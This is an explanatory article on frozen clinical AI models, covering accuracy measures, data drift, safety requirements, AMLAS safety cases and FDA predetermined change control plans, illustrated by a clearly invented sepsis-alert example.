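# Frozen clinical AI models: monitoring in use and the approval of updates

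## What a frozen clinical model is and how its safety is defined

A frozen clinical model is a machine-learning model for patient care whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Regulators usually call such a model "locked". Most clinical AI is frozen. The manufacturer trains the model, tests it and freezes it, and the hospital then watches for signs that it no longer works safely. Hospitals, patients and diseases keep changing, so the model may come to fit them less well. Letting the model change too would create a different risk, because nobody would have tested the version used on patients. The debate about updates is largely about how to weigh these two risks.

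### From patient data to a decision

A clinical model takes in data about one patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, and returns a number, usually an estimated probability that the patient has or will develop some condition. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions two examples. One is a conventional regression that predicts who will need a permanent stoma after surgery for colon cancer. The other is a deep-learning model that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings of a heart that is beating normally. Both models turn inputs into an output using numbers called parameters, which training sets from the records of past patients.

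Before a nurse or surgeon can act on a predicted probability, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the value above which the patient gets the alert, the referral or the operation. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this choice should be based on medical reasons, and they illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for every woman who has it for a cancer. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for the same model.

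### Frozen, versioned and continually learning models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has defined locked models in similar terms for years. Its 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* described a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and "does not change with use". The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* adds that nobody can update the model's parameters or configuration. The 2019 paper allows manual updates to locked algorithms, so locking rules out only changes that come about through use, although the glossary's wording, read literally, would forbid any change. Because the glossary includes configuration, a hospital that lowers an alert threshold has updated the model, even if the parameters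 stay the same.

A versioned model changes in distinct steps. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by the FDA scientists Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, lists the usual triggers for a step: a known change in the inputs, an observed drop in performance, a large stock of new training data, or new technology. Between steps the model is frozen, so evaluators can test a fixed version. A continually learning model adjusts itself with each new case or task, which may help it keep up with a changing hospital but may also produce behaviour that nobody has evaluated. Burgon and colleagues call versioned models "adaptive", but the FDA's glossary gives that word as a synonym for continual learning, so "versioned" is the safer term.

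Updates vary widely in size, and the smallest is moving a threshold. Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities to match observed rates without changing the rest of the model. Retraining refits some or all of the parameters on new or enlarged data.

### How to measure accuracy: an invented sepsis alert

In this invented example, a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have or develop sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A frozen model scores every patient and sends a nurse an alert when the score crosses a threshold, at most once per admission. The model flags 800 of the 1,000 patients with sepsis and 1,900 of the 19,000 without it, for a total of 2,700 alerts a year, or about 52 a week.

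| Measure | What it is | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag | 17,100 of 19,000, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | 800 of 2,700, or 30% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates | Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have sepsis |

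Seven alerts in ten are false, even though the model's specificity is 90%. Patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among those without it still produces many false alerts. Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common the condition is. By contrast, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* says that sensitivity and specificity are generally considered stable for a given test.

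Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. Statisticians measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91 among 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors relying on the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly had cancer.

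Real sepsis alerts can perform worse than the invented one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used electronic patient record system. Their data covered 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At Epic's recommended threshold for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%, and 14.5% of the flagged patients went on to develop sepsis.

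Even those figures overstate the model's performance. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the usual evaluation uses only each patient's highest score, taken from the hours before onset if the patient developed sepsis. When Tuttle and colleagues instead evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. An accuracy figure for such a model therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it was calculated per patient or per prediction.

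### Three forms of drift

All these measures describe a model at one time and place. The FDA's request for comment *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledges that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Such tests miss drift. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) define three forms of drift: a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X; in P(Y), the frequency of the outcome Y; or in P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome for a patient with given inputs.

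Inputs change when hospitals measure or record things differently, or when patients behave differently. Leung and colleagues study a model that uses readings from a wearable sensor to warn people with type 1 diabetes of low blood glucose. The readings can shift because the sensor ages, because a new type of sensor is used, or because patients have a habit of "riding high", which means eating extra carbohydrate before an expected busy day to avoid a low. A new convention for coding diagnoses may be enough to change the inputs of models that read health records, according to *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*.

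A change in the inputs does not necessarily make the model worse. After Leung and colleagues corrected for sample size, the periods of highly variable glucose in the diabetes data were the furthest from the training data, but the model's sensitivity rose in those periods.

The frequency of the outcome changes when a disease spreads or recedes. COVID-19, for example, became a new cause of sepsis. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found sepsis from COVID-19 in 1.5% of admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022, and presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1%. In the invented alert example, if sepsis became half as common and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only 17% of alerts would be correct. If sepsis became twice as common, 47% would be correct, but there would be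 65 alerts a week instead of 52. A change in frequency particularly affects calibration, though *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* notes that such a difference is easy to correct for, at least in simple linear models.

The third form, which many authors call concept drift, is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Shappell and colleagues found that 33.4% of patients with COVID-19 sepsis died in the first quarter of their study and 14.9% in the last. A model trained on the early patients would have badly overstated the risk of death for the later ones. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* says that a model trained on unvaccinated patients would likewise "dangerously overestimate" the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated. This form can be hard to notice because the inputs may look the same as before, and only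 the outcomes, which come later, show the change.

In practice the three tend to occur together, as they did in 2020. The terms are also used inconsistently. In the FDA's glossary, "data drift" means changes in the inputs only, but the agency's request for comment uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably.

### From hazard to requirement

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a patient with sepsis in the invented hospital whom nobody treats in time. A system safety requirement is a condition that the software, the staff and the care pathway must together meet to keep the hazard acceptably unlikely. A model safety requirement is the measurable part of that condition that the model must meet. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that reads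 X-rays for cancer screening. Its requirements would probably include rates of true and false positives, and the right rates depend on how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the output. A model that is safe enough in a clinic where a radiologist reads every image may therefore not be safe enough in one where nobody does.

For this reason, accuracy alone does not make a model safe. Van Calster and colleagues state that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model is fit to guide decisions. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) explains that a wrong output may do no harm because someone catches it. The paper cites a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics in which reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters, of which 67 reached the final notes. It also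 explains that a correct output can do harm if there are more alerts or referrals than the staff can handle.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model as COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020. From three weeks before each health system's first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts per day rose by 43%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been no less accurate than before, but their volume was still a problem for the nurses who had to answer them.

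### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer is legally responsible for the device, and the deployer is the hospital or clinic that uses it. The regulator decides whether and on what terms the device may go on the market. European law divides the work in a similar way. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues explain in *The EU AI Act* (2026) that the "provider", usually the manufacturer, must show that the system conforms to the rules, document it and manage its quality. The hospital must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep logs and assign competent people to oversee it. National authorities enforce both sets of duties.

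The division is less clear than it sounds. For example, Epic suggests a threshold for its sepsis model, but each health system picks its own, so the hospital decides how many alerts its nurses see. In the joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies want a model's accuracy checked on the patients it will serve before it goes into use, and monitored from then on. They consider monitoring even more necessary if the system keeps learning.

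### When a frozen model breaks a requirement

Suppose the invented hospital and the model's manufacturer have agreed on two safety requirements. Sensitivity must be at least 75%, both overall and in each patient group on an agreed list. The model may send at most 60 alerts a week, because the staff who answer them cannot properly assess more patients than that.

The clause about groups is there because an average can hide poor performance in one group. In the Boston data, sensitivity was 62% overall but 35% among patients under 34, where the model flagged 19 of 54 cases. With the invented alert, if 100 of the 1,000 sepsis patients belonged to a listed group and the model found only 60 of those 100, overall sensitivity could still be 80%.

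At 52 alerts a week, the model meets the second requirement with some room to spare. But specificity could fall from 90% to 87%, perhaps because a bad winter for respiratory infections gives more patients without sepsis a fever and a fast pulse. False alerts would then rise from 1,900 to 2,470 a year. With the 800 true alerts, that makes 3,270 a year, or about 63 a week, which is over the hospital's limit even though sensitivity is still 80% and the model's parameters haven't changed. At that sensitivity, the model exceeds the limit once specificity falls below about 87.8%. The hospital could raise the threshold to reduce alerts, but the model would probably then miss more patients with sepsis, and it can lose only 50 of its 800 true alerts a year and still meet the first requirement.

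## The case for freezing the model and reviewing every change

When a frozen model breaks or nearly breaks a safety requirement, somebody has to change the model, its settings or the care around it. The most cautious position is that people should review every proposed update against the safety requirements of the whole clinical system before changing the model. Supporters of this position, who include safety engineers and some manufacturers, accept that models sometimes need updating, but they object to using a new version on patients before anyone has shown that it is safe.

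Supporters of freezing start by arguing that the effects of a change are harder to trace in a machine learning model than in ordinary software. A programmer who changes one rule can often work out which functions depend on it and test those, but retraining can change every parameter in a model at once. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model. Test results for the old version therefore don't show that the retrained one meets its requirements. Even if the two versions give the same output for nearly all patients, the exceptions may all belong to one group.

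A single fault in a learned model is hard to correct. When developers find an error in testing, they usually can't trace it to a line of code, so they gather more data, retrain and test again. The new version may then do worse at something the old one did well.

Freezing also makes faults easier to trace. Suppose a nurse reports in March that the sepsis alert missed a patient in January. With a frozen model, an engineer can run the January data through the same version, get the same score and look for the cause. If the model has kept changing, the version that produced the score may not have been saved. Each patient since then may also have had a score from a slightly different version, so it is hard to tell whether the miss is part of a pattern.

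Staff get to know a model that stays the same. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) describes software that marks suspicious tissue on slides from prostate biopsies. When tissue cores lie very close together on a slide, the software may mark too much tissue, which makes the tumour seem longer than it is. A pathologist who knows this can measure the tumour again on such slides. That knowledge may be out of date after an update, and Jia and colleagues want clinicians to be told about any new behaviour and any change in how the software fails.

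### What two manufacturers do

There is some evidence of how companies apply this. *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare* (Laher and colleagues, 2022) draws on the practice of two manufacturers to examine how well AMLAS suits medical products. AMLAS is a method for assuring machine learning that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021.

Manufacturer A freezes its model and then monitors it. If a proposed change affects the system safety requirements, a multidisciplinary team has to approve it. Manufacturer B first asks why it is changing the model at all, and it keeps a log of changes. Asking this helps screen out unnecessary updates, since retraining that corrects no known fault may not improve the model and could break something that works.

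Manufacturer A may also recalibrate its model at each new site. Two hospitals that bought the same frozen product could then get different probabilities for the same patient, and a reviewer with evidence from one hospital would need to check whether it holds at the other. So even a company that freezes its model routinely makes small updates.

Two companies are a very small sample, and some of the people describing the companies' practice also co-wrote the paper. The account shows that manufacturers can work this way, but it can't show how common the practice is or how much harm it prevents.

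### From a hazard to the model's share of the work

The safety requirements against which a change is reviewed come from the hazards of the clinical pathway. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which adapts AMLAS for health care, tells manufacturers to look for hazards before they begin the AMLAS stages. It advises them to involve clinicians explicitly, because engineers and safety specialists alone are unlikely to identify the hazards correctly and in time.

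Most of the techniques that NHS Digital lists are systematic ways of asking what could go wrong. One of them, SHARD, applies five prompts to each flow of information: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For the invented sepsis alert, "omission" would cover a missing alert for a patient with sepsis, and "commission" an alert for a patient who doesn't have it. "Late" might be an alert that waits for a delayed blood result, and "incorrect" an alert that reaches the wrong patient's nurse. An engineer could think of all of these, but a nurse might add that alerts at the change of shift tend to be missed because neither the outgoing nor the incoming nurse takes responsibility for them.

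The team then writes system safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable. According to Hawkins and colleagues, that level can come from the performance of the existing system, from published standards, or from people who know the setting well. Suppose the invented hospital decides that staff must recognise at least 90% of sepsis cases in time to treat them, and that nurses on their ordinary rounds notice 60% of the patients whom the model misses. A model with a sensitivity of 75% is then just good enough, because it finds 75 patients in 100 and the nurses find 15 of the other 25. The hospital could have arrived at its 75% requirement this way.

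The calculation depends on the nurses as much as on the model. If they come to trust the alert and look less carefully at patients without one, they might find only 40% of the missed cases, and the total would fall to 85% with no change in the software. Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to allow for this tendency, called automation bias, when deciding how much the model has to do. The patients the model misses may also be the ones nurses find hardest to recognise, in which case 60% was too optimistic.

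### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for turning these requirements into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, stress that such an argument is valid only while its stated assumptions and context hold. The method has six stages, and a team that finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

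In the first stage the team decides what the safety case covers and which system safety requirements the model must meet. It describes the clinical pathway, the surrounding software and the people who check the output. Details of the pathway can matter a great deal. For example, Hawkins and colleagues mention that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are very sensitive to the admission criteria. Those criteria differ between hospitals and depend on how many beds are free.

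The second stage translates the model's share into measurable requirements. Nobody can measure a model's safety directly, so the team needs stand-ins such as sensitivity in each patient group. AMLAS always requires targets for performance and for robustness, meaning how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. For example, the sepsis alert might have to keep its sensitivity when a common blood test is missing. NHS Digital adds a requirement on data drift and warns that a high overall score is weak evidence of performance on rare forms of a disease if the data contain few examples of them.

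The third stage covers the data, which have to be relevant to the setting, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers had specialists agree on the correct labels through discussion instead of by majority vote. An update that only improves the labels on old data can therefore change the model's behaviour considerably.

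The fourth stage is the training itself, with a log of the main decisions, such as why the developers chose a particular threshold. In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the chosen model. They run at least one check for every requirement, using data that the developers have never seen and that the verifiers have picked to make the model fail. The data must stay secret because developers who know the test cases can fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Frequent updates make this harder, because the developers learn something about the hidden data each time a version fails, and the manufacturer has to keep finding new cases.

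In the last stage, deployment, the team connects the model to the hospital's other systems and tests the combined system in realistic scenarios. A new version can run in shadow for a while, producing scores that nobody acts on while the old version stays in use. The team lists the errors it expects from the model and prepares a response to each. It also has to monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold, and show that the model still meets its requirements in use. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to repeat this stage for every later update.

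Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the method to the AI Clinician, a system that supports decisions about sepsis treatment. They value the method because it links each hazard to the requirements on the model. A reviewer of an update needs these links more than anything else, because they show which hazard gets worse when a particular performance figure drops.

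AMLAS provides the least guidance on what happens after deployment. Hawkins and colleagues include the claim that the model's observed behaviour stays within its requirements, but refer readers elsewhere for how to support it. Laher and colleagues found too little guidance on monitoring and modification in AMLAS's last stage.

The NHS supplement fills part of the gap. NHS Digital points out that the manufacturer won't always be on site, so manufacturer and hospital must be clear about how they will share routine monitoring of the model. Both need to be vigilant because a gradual decline is difficult to spot, and they need fail-safes and contingency plans ready. A manufacturer that says it can monitor the model alone should have to produce clear evidence. The two must also agree how to carry out any change to the model and who is responsible for managing it, so that the model continues to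 meet its safety requirements.

NHS Digital's advice on modification is sensible, but it is only a few sentences long and gives no limits, intervals or steps for approval. NHS Digital also had to attach it to a part of the AMLAS argument about monitoring for wrong outputs, because the argument has no separate claim about updates. A hospital that follows both documents still has to write its own change control procedure.

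### A safety case for prostate cancer software

Jia and colleagues carried out such an analysis for the Paige Prostate Suite. The software examines digital biopsy slides, flags those that may contain cancer, marks the spot most likely to be cancerous and suggests a Gleason score, the usual grade for prostate cancer. Pathologists make the final diagnosis. The software already had regulatory approvals when three NHS trusts introduced it, so Jia and colleagues looked for hazards that arise only once it is part of a hospital's routine.

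After the path of a biopsy was mapped from the patient to the final report, a team with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds applied the five SHARD prompts to it and found eight hazards. The team rated each hazard by how likely it was and how much harm it could do. They rated missing a cancer on a slide as a moderate risk, because it was unlikely but could be fatal. They rated delayed output as a minor risk, because a pathologist can always report without the software. An engineer looking only at the software would probably have rated a failure to produce any output as serious.

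Some of the causes lay outside the model. One hospital didn't want the software to have access to patients' identities, so its staff had to remove them from the slides and match the results to the patients afterwards. This created a new risk of matching a result to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists dealt with it by generating a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist opens from the laboratory's own system.

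A change to the display shows why reviewers want to look at helpful updates too. The version with US approval marks only the single most suspicious spot on a slide. In an earlier study, the software correctly classified a slide as cancerous but put its marker on a benign area. One pathologist had correctly diagnosed cancer on that slide but changed the diagnosis to benign after looking at the output. The version for the UK and Europe adds a map of all the suspicious tissue, and Jia and colleagues judged that this reduced the risk from a misplaced marker. But they then had to consider that the map could cover too little of the tumour, too much tissue, or only benign tissue. A test of how accurately the software classifies slides would not have revealed these problems with the marker and the map.

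Each released version of the Paige software is fixed and identical at all three trusts, with no settings for local staff to adjust. By contrast, Manufacturer A recalibrates at each site. Hospitals that use the same version can pool their evidence and warn each other of faults. A locally calibrated version may fit a hospital's patients better, but the hospital then has less evidence about the version it uses.

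The ratings in the prostate safety case are judgements that draw on the authors' own experience with the software, and two of the authors worked for Paige. The local safety and evaluation teams still had to fill in the lowest level of the argument, where test results and other evidence should go. The authors also did not have enough data from use to calculate how often each hazard occurs.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* has since added more data from use, covering 1,613 cases at the three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. The study began with a period without AI. In the next two phases, the pathologists completed and locked their own reports before they saw the software's output, and any important disagreement had to be settled before the report became final. The same arrangement would suit an updated version, since it would expose the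 new version's errors with the pathologist's own diagnosis already on record.

### Reviewing a retrained sepsis alert

Suppose the manufacturer of the invented sepsis alert retrains the model and offers the hospital a new version. Immunosuppressed patients are one of the groups on the agreed list. Their immune systems are weak, often because of medication, so they may not develop the fever that would alert a nurse. They account for 100 of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis cases a year.

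| | Requirement | Version in use | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sepsis patients flagged | At least 750 of 1,000 | 800 | 840 |
| Alerts a week | At most 60 | 52 | 58 |
| Immunosuppressed sepsis patients flagged | At least 75 of 100 | 78 | 70 |
| Other sepsis patients flagged | No separate requirement | 722 of 900 | 770 of 900 |

The update fails because sensitivity in immunosuppressed patients drops to 70%, below the required 75%. As the third row shows, the updated model misses 30 patients with sepsis in this group, up from 22. A reviewer who looked only at the first two rows would approve the update, because it finds 40 more patients a year and stays within the limit on alerts.

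If nurses notice 60% of the cases that the model misses, the hospital currently recognises about 91% of sepsis cases among immunosuppressed patients. With the new version it would recognise 88%, which is below the system requirement of 90%. The real figure would probably be lower still, because sepsis without a fever is harder for nurses to spot too.

The review would also find a smaller problem, which is that the new version only narrowly meets the limit of 60 alerts a week. Its specificity is about 88.5%, and the nurses would get more than 60 alerts if it fell below 88%. The version in use has a margin of about two percentage points, so a bad winter could push the new version over the limit while the current one would have stayed within it.

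The manufacturer might attribute the drop among immunosuppressed patients to chance, since with only 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% is compatible with a true value between about 60% and 78%. Running both versions on the same patients gives a better comparison. If the new version missed ten patients that the old one found, and found two that the old one missed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time.

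The safety case has to show that the new version meets the requirement, so the reviewers don't have to prove that it is worse than the old one. A result of 70 out of 100 doesn't show that the requirement is met, but by the same standard neither does the old version's 78 out of 100, since its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a model with a measured sensitivity of 78% is above 75%, the hospital would need about 730 immunosuppressed patients with sepsis, and it would take more than seven years to see that many. Requirements for small groups are therefore hard to verify at one hospital, and the manufacturer would have to pool cases from several.

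A more serious objection is that the update helps far more patients than it hurts. It finds 48 more among the other 900 patients and 8 fewer among the immunosuppressed, so someone who only counts patients would accept it. Defenders of review answer that the hospital set a minimum for each group in advance so that no group would be harmed to improve the average. If the hospital now thinks the minimum is wrong, it can change the requirement openly and record its reasons in the safety case, but it shouldn't waive the requirement because one update looks attractive. The hospital also has better options than accepting the update as it is.

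It can reject the update, which protects the immunosuppressed patients but gives up the 40 additional detections a year.

The hospital can use the new version only for patients who aren't immunosuppressed and keep the old one for those who are. On these figures the two versions together would find 848 patients, more than either would find alone. The hospital would then have to maintain both versions and know which one to use for each patient. Some patients take immunosuppressive drugs that another hospital prescribed and that don't appear in their records, so they would get the wrong version. If sensitivity among these patients is the same as among other immunosuppressed patients, sensitivity for the whole immunosuppressed group stays above 75% as long as the records correctly identify at least five in eight of the group. The combination also needs its own alert count and review, because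 nobody has tested the two versions together.

Or the hospital can send the model back for retraining. The manufacturer would first want to know why sensitivity fell. Perhaps the new training data contained too few immunosuppressed patients, an imbalance that the third AMLAS stage should have caught. Lowering the threshold for this group alone might be quicker. The new version leaves room for two more alerts a week, or 104 a year, and it needs to detect at least five more patients in the group. The lower threshold would work if it produced no more than about 20 false alerts for each additional patient found, but it would use up nearly all the remaining room. The hospital would still have to check the threshold on cases not used to choose it.

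### Reassessing only what has changed

Under current practice, the next version would go through the whole of AMLAS again. Picardi and colleagues think this is disproportionate for small changes. They propose "transfer assurance", in which the team keeps parts of the safety case and reassesses the rest. They took the name from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a trained neural network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

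Before the first release, the team picks out the assumptions that the safety case depends on and builds a monitor for each. If developers trained a speech recogniser only on adults, for example, they need a monitor that detects children's voices. The safety case for the sepsis alert might depend on a tenth of the sepsis patients being immunosuppressed and most blood results arriving within two hours. The hospital can check both figures without knowing whether any individual alert was right, which is useful because the correct answer is often not available while a model is in use.

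When a monitor shows that an assumption no longer holds, it sets off a response trigger. Developers can also start the process themselves if they want to improve the model. People then assess what the change means for the safety case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect anyone to automate this step, since it requires understanding why the monitor exists and what the argument was.

Suppose the invented hospital opens a transplant unit and its share of immunosuppressed patients doubles. Average sensitivity would hardly change, but the evidence for immunosuppressed patients may have come mostly from cancer patients, who take different drugs from transplant patients. The assessors might decide not to use the alert in the new unit for now. With that restriction, which Picardi and colleagues regard as a legitimate outcome, the model can stay frozen. If the assessors decide on retraining, the team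 chooses a method that limits how much of the safety case it has to redo. It reapplies only the relevant AMLAS activities, then updates the safety case and the monitors.

This proposal conflicts somewhat with the case for full review. If small changes in the data have unpredictable effects, it is hard to know in advance which evidence is still valid. Keeping some layers fixed doesn't solve this, because the retrained layers can still change the output for any patient. The safest parts of the argument to reuse are probably those that don't depend on the new parameters, such as the hazard analysis or the checks on labels for old data. The final tests would still have to cover every requirement and every patient group.

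Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no method yet for assuring part of a model that learns in steps. They also knew of no guidance on whether a team that finds poor performance in one group should gather more data, label the data more finely or narrow the model's use. The reviewers of the sepsis alert face much the same choice. Most of the paper's examples come from self-driving cars, and Picardi and colleagues left health care applications to future work.

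### The cost of waiting

The main objection to reviewing every change is that it is slow, and delay also does harm. If the retrained sepsis alert had been safe for every group, a six-month review would have meant that the model missed about 20 more patients with sepsis. Nobody would have reported those misses as failures of the review. A manufacturer that expects a long and expensive process may also decide that a modest improvement isn't worth submitting, or save up several changes and submit them together. Submitting changes together undermines one of the main reasons for freezing the model, because a fault is harder to trace when several things changed at once.

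A hospital can restrict a dangerous model's use or switch it off without waiting for an update, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts in 2020. This handles urgent problems, but patients still lose the benefit of a better model until the update arrives. How much they lose depends on how quickly frozen models go out of date and how much a typical update improves them. Picardi and colleagues call retraining costly and complex but give no figures for the delay.

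Another approach is to scale the review to the change. The *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS breast screening programme* classes routine upgrades as minor if they don't fundamentally alter the test's performance, and makers don't have to resubmit them. More significant modifications need a new application, with accuracy and impact as the main considerations. For products that learn continuously, the guidance favours periodic system-wide updates, each preceded by an evaluation, because continuous updates may lead to "drift".

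It is hard to tell which changes are minor. The retrained sepsis alert looked like a routine improvement, with the same inputs and purpose and slightly better sensitivity. Its effect on immunosuppressed patients was discovered only because someone tested for it. A workable form of the cautious position would therefore be to test every update against every model safety requirement, which is fairly quick once the test data exist, and to keep the full hazard analysis for updates that fail a test or that change the model's use, its users or what they see. A predetermined change control plan goes further, since the regulator approves the kinds of change and the tests for them before the manufacturer makes any changes.

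## The case for approving planned changes in advance

Reviewing every update separately makes patients wait for improvements the manufacturer could have foreseen. A company that sells a sepsis alert knows from the start that it will want to retrain the model on newer patients. Supporters of advance approval think the regulator should review the plan for retraining, and the tests each new version must pass, when it reviews the device. The manufacturer could then release any version that passes those tests, without having to apply again. The model stays frozen between updates, as it does under full review.

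According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a manufacturer that wants to change it later generally has to make a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as a way to avoid these new submissions.

### What a plan contains

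The FDA's current advice is in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it issued in August 2025 to replace the FDA's December 2024 edition. A plan has three components. The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance that the device should have after each one. The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the evaluation and the release. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control. A plan for the invented sepsis alert might look like this:

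| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might commit to |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain once a year on recent admissions, with the same inputs and for the same patients |
| Protocol: data | Label cases by one fixed definition of sepsis, and test on hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: retraining | Change the parameters and the threshold, but not the list of inputs |
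| Protocol: evaluation | Show a sensitivity of at least 75% overall and in each listed group, with at most 60 alerts a week |
| Protocol: release | Run the new version in shadow for a month, tell the nurses what has changed, and keep the old version ready |
| Impact assessment | Retraining may help most patients and harm a small group, so every listed group needs its own test |

The retrained version that missed too many immunosuppressed patients would fail this plan's tests, but only because someone had listed that group before the retraining. A plan's tests cover only the problems its writers anticipated, so they can miss others that a reviewer could notice in the finished update.

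The FDA authorises the plan as part of the device, and each listed change has to meet the same standard as the device. No FDA reviewer then sees the updates, so the FDA relies heavily on the manufacturer's quality system. For devices that need premarket approval, the strictest pathway, the FDA must refuse the plan if the manufacturer's methods or controls break the quality rules. The agency also wants the labelling to warn users that an update may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they should use it.

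### Changes that fall outside the plan

A PCCP has to be specific. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan does not permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For example, the manufacturer of the sepsis alert could not use its plan to have the model predict heart attacks or adjust itself after each patient.

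A significant change that isn't in the plan will probably need a new submission. The FDA supplies a flowchart to help manufacturers decide whether one is needed (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Manufacturers can still make changes too small to have ever needed a submission, whether or not the plan lists them.

The manufacturer can also abandon a planned change or submit it for ordinary review, but it may not release a version that has failed the agreed tests. The FDA would treat such a release as a deviation from the plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law. Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

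### Few devices have one

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP. Only 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users.

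Dabek and his colleagues call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may simply have no need for a plan because they don't intend to retrain their models. Others may expect only one update in five years and find a normal submission less work. The count doesn't show how many of the 43 manufacturers have used their plans, or whether patients were better off when they did.

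At least one device has been updated under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without a biopsy. The FDA had authorised the plan with the original device. The new version had to meet the same overall sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients who were not in the training data. For subgroups of patients, its performance could not fall below the previous version's by more than an agreed margin.

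The FDA published a broader draft document on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life in January 2025, but had not completed it by the autumn of 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, include completing this document and drafting advice on generative AI.

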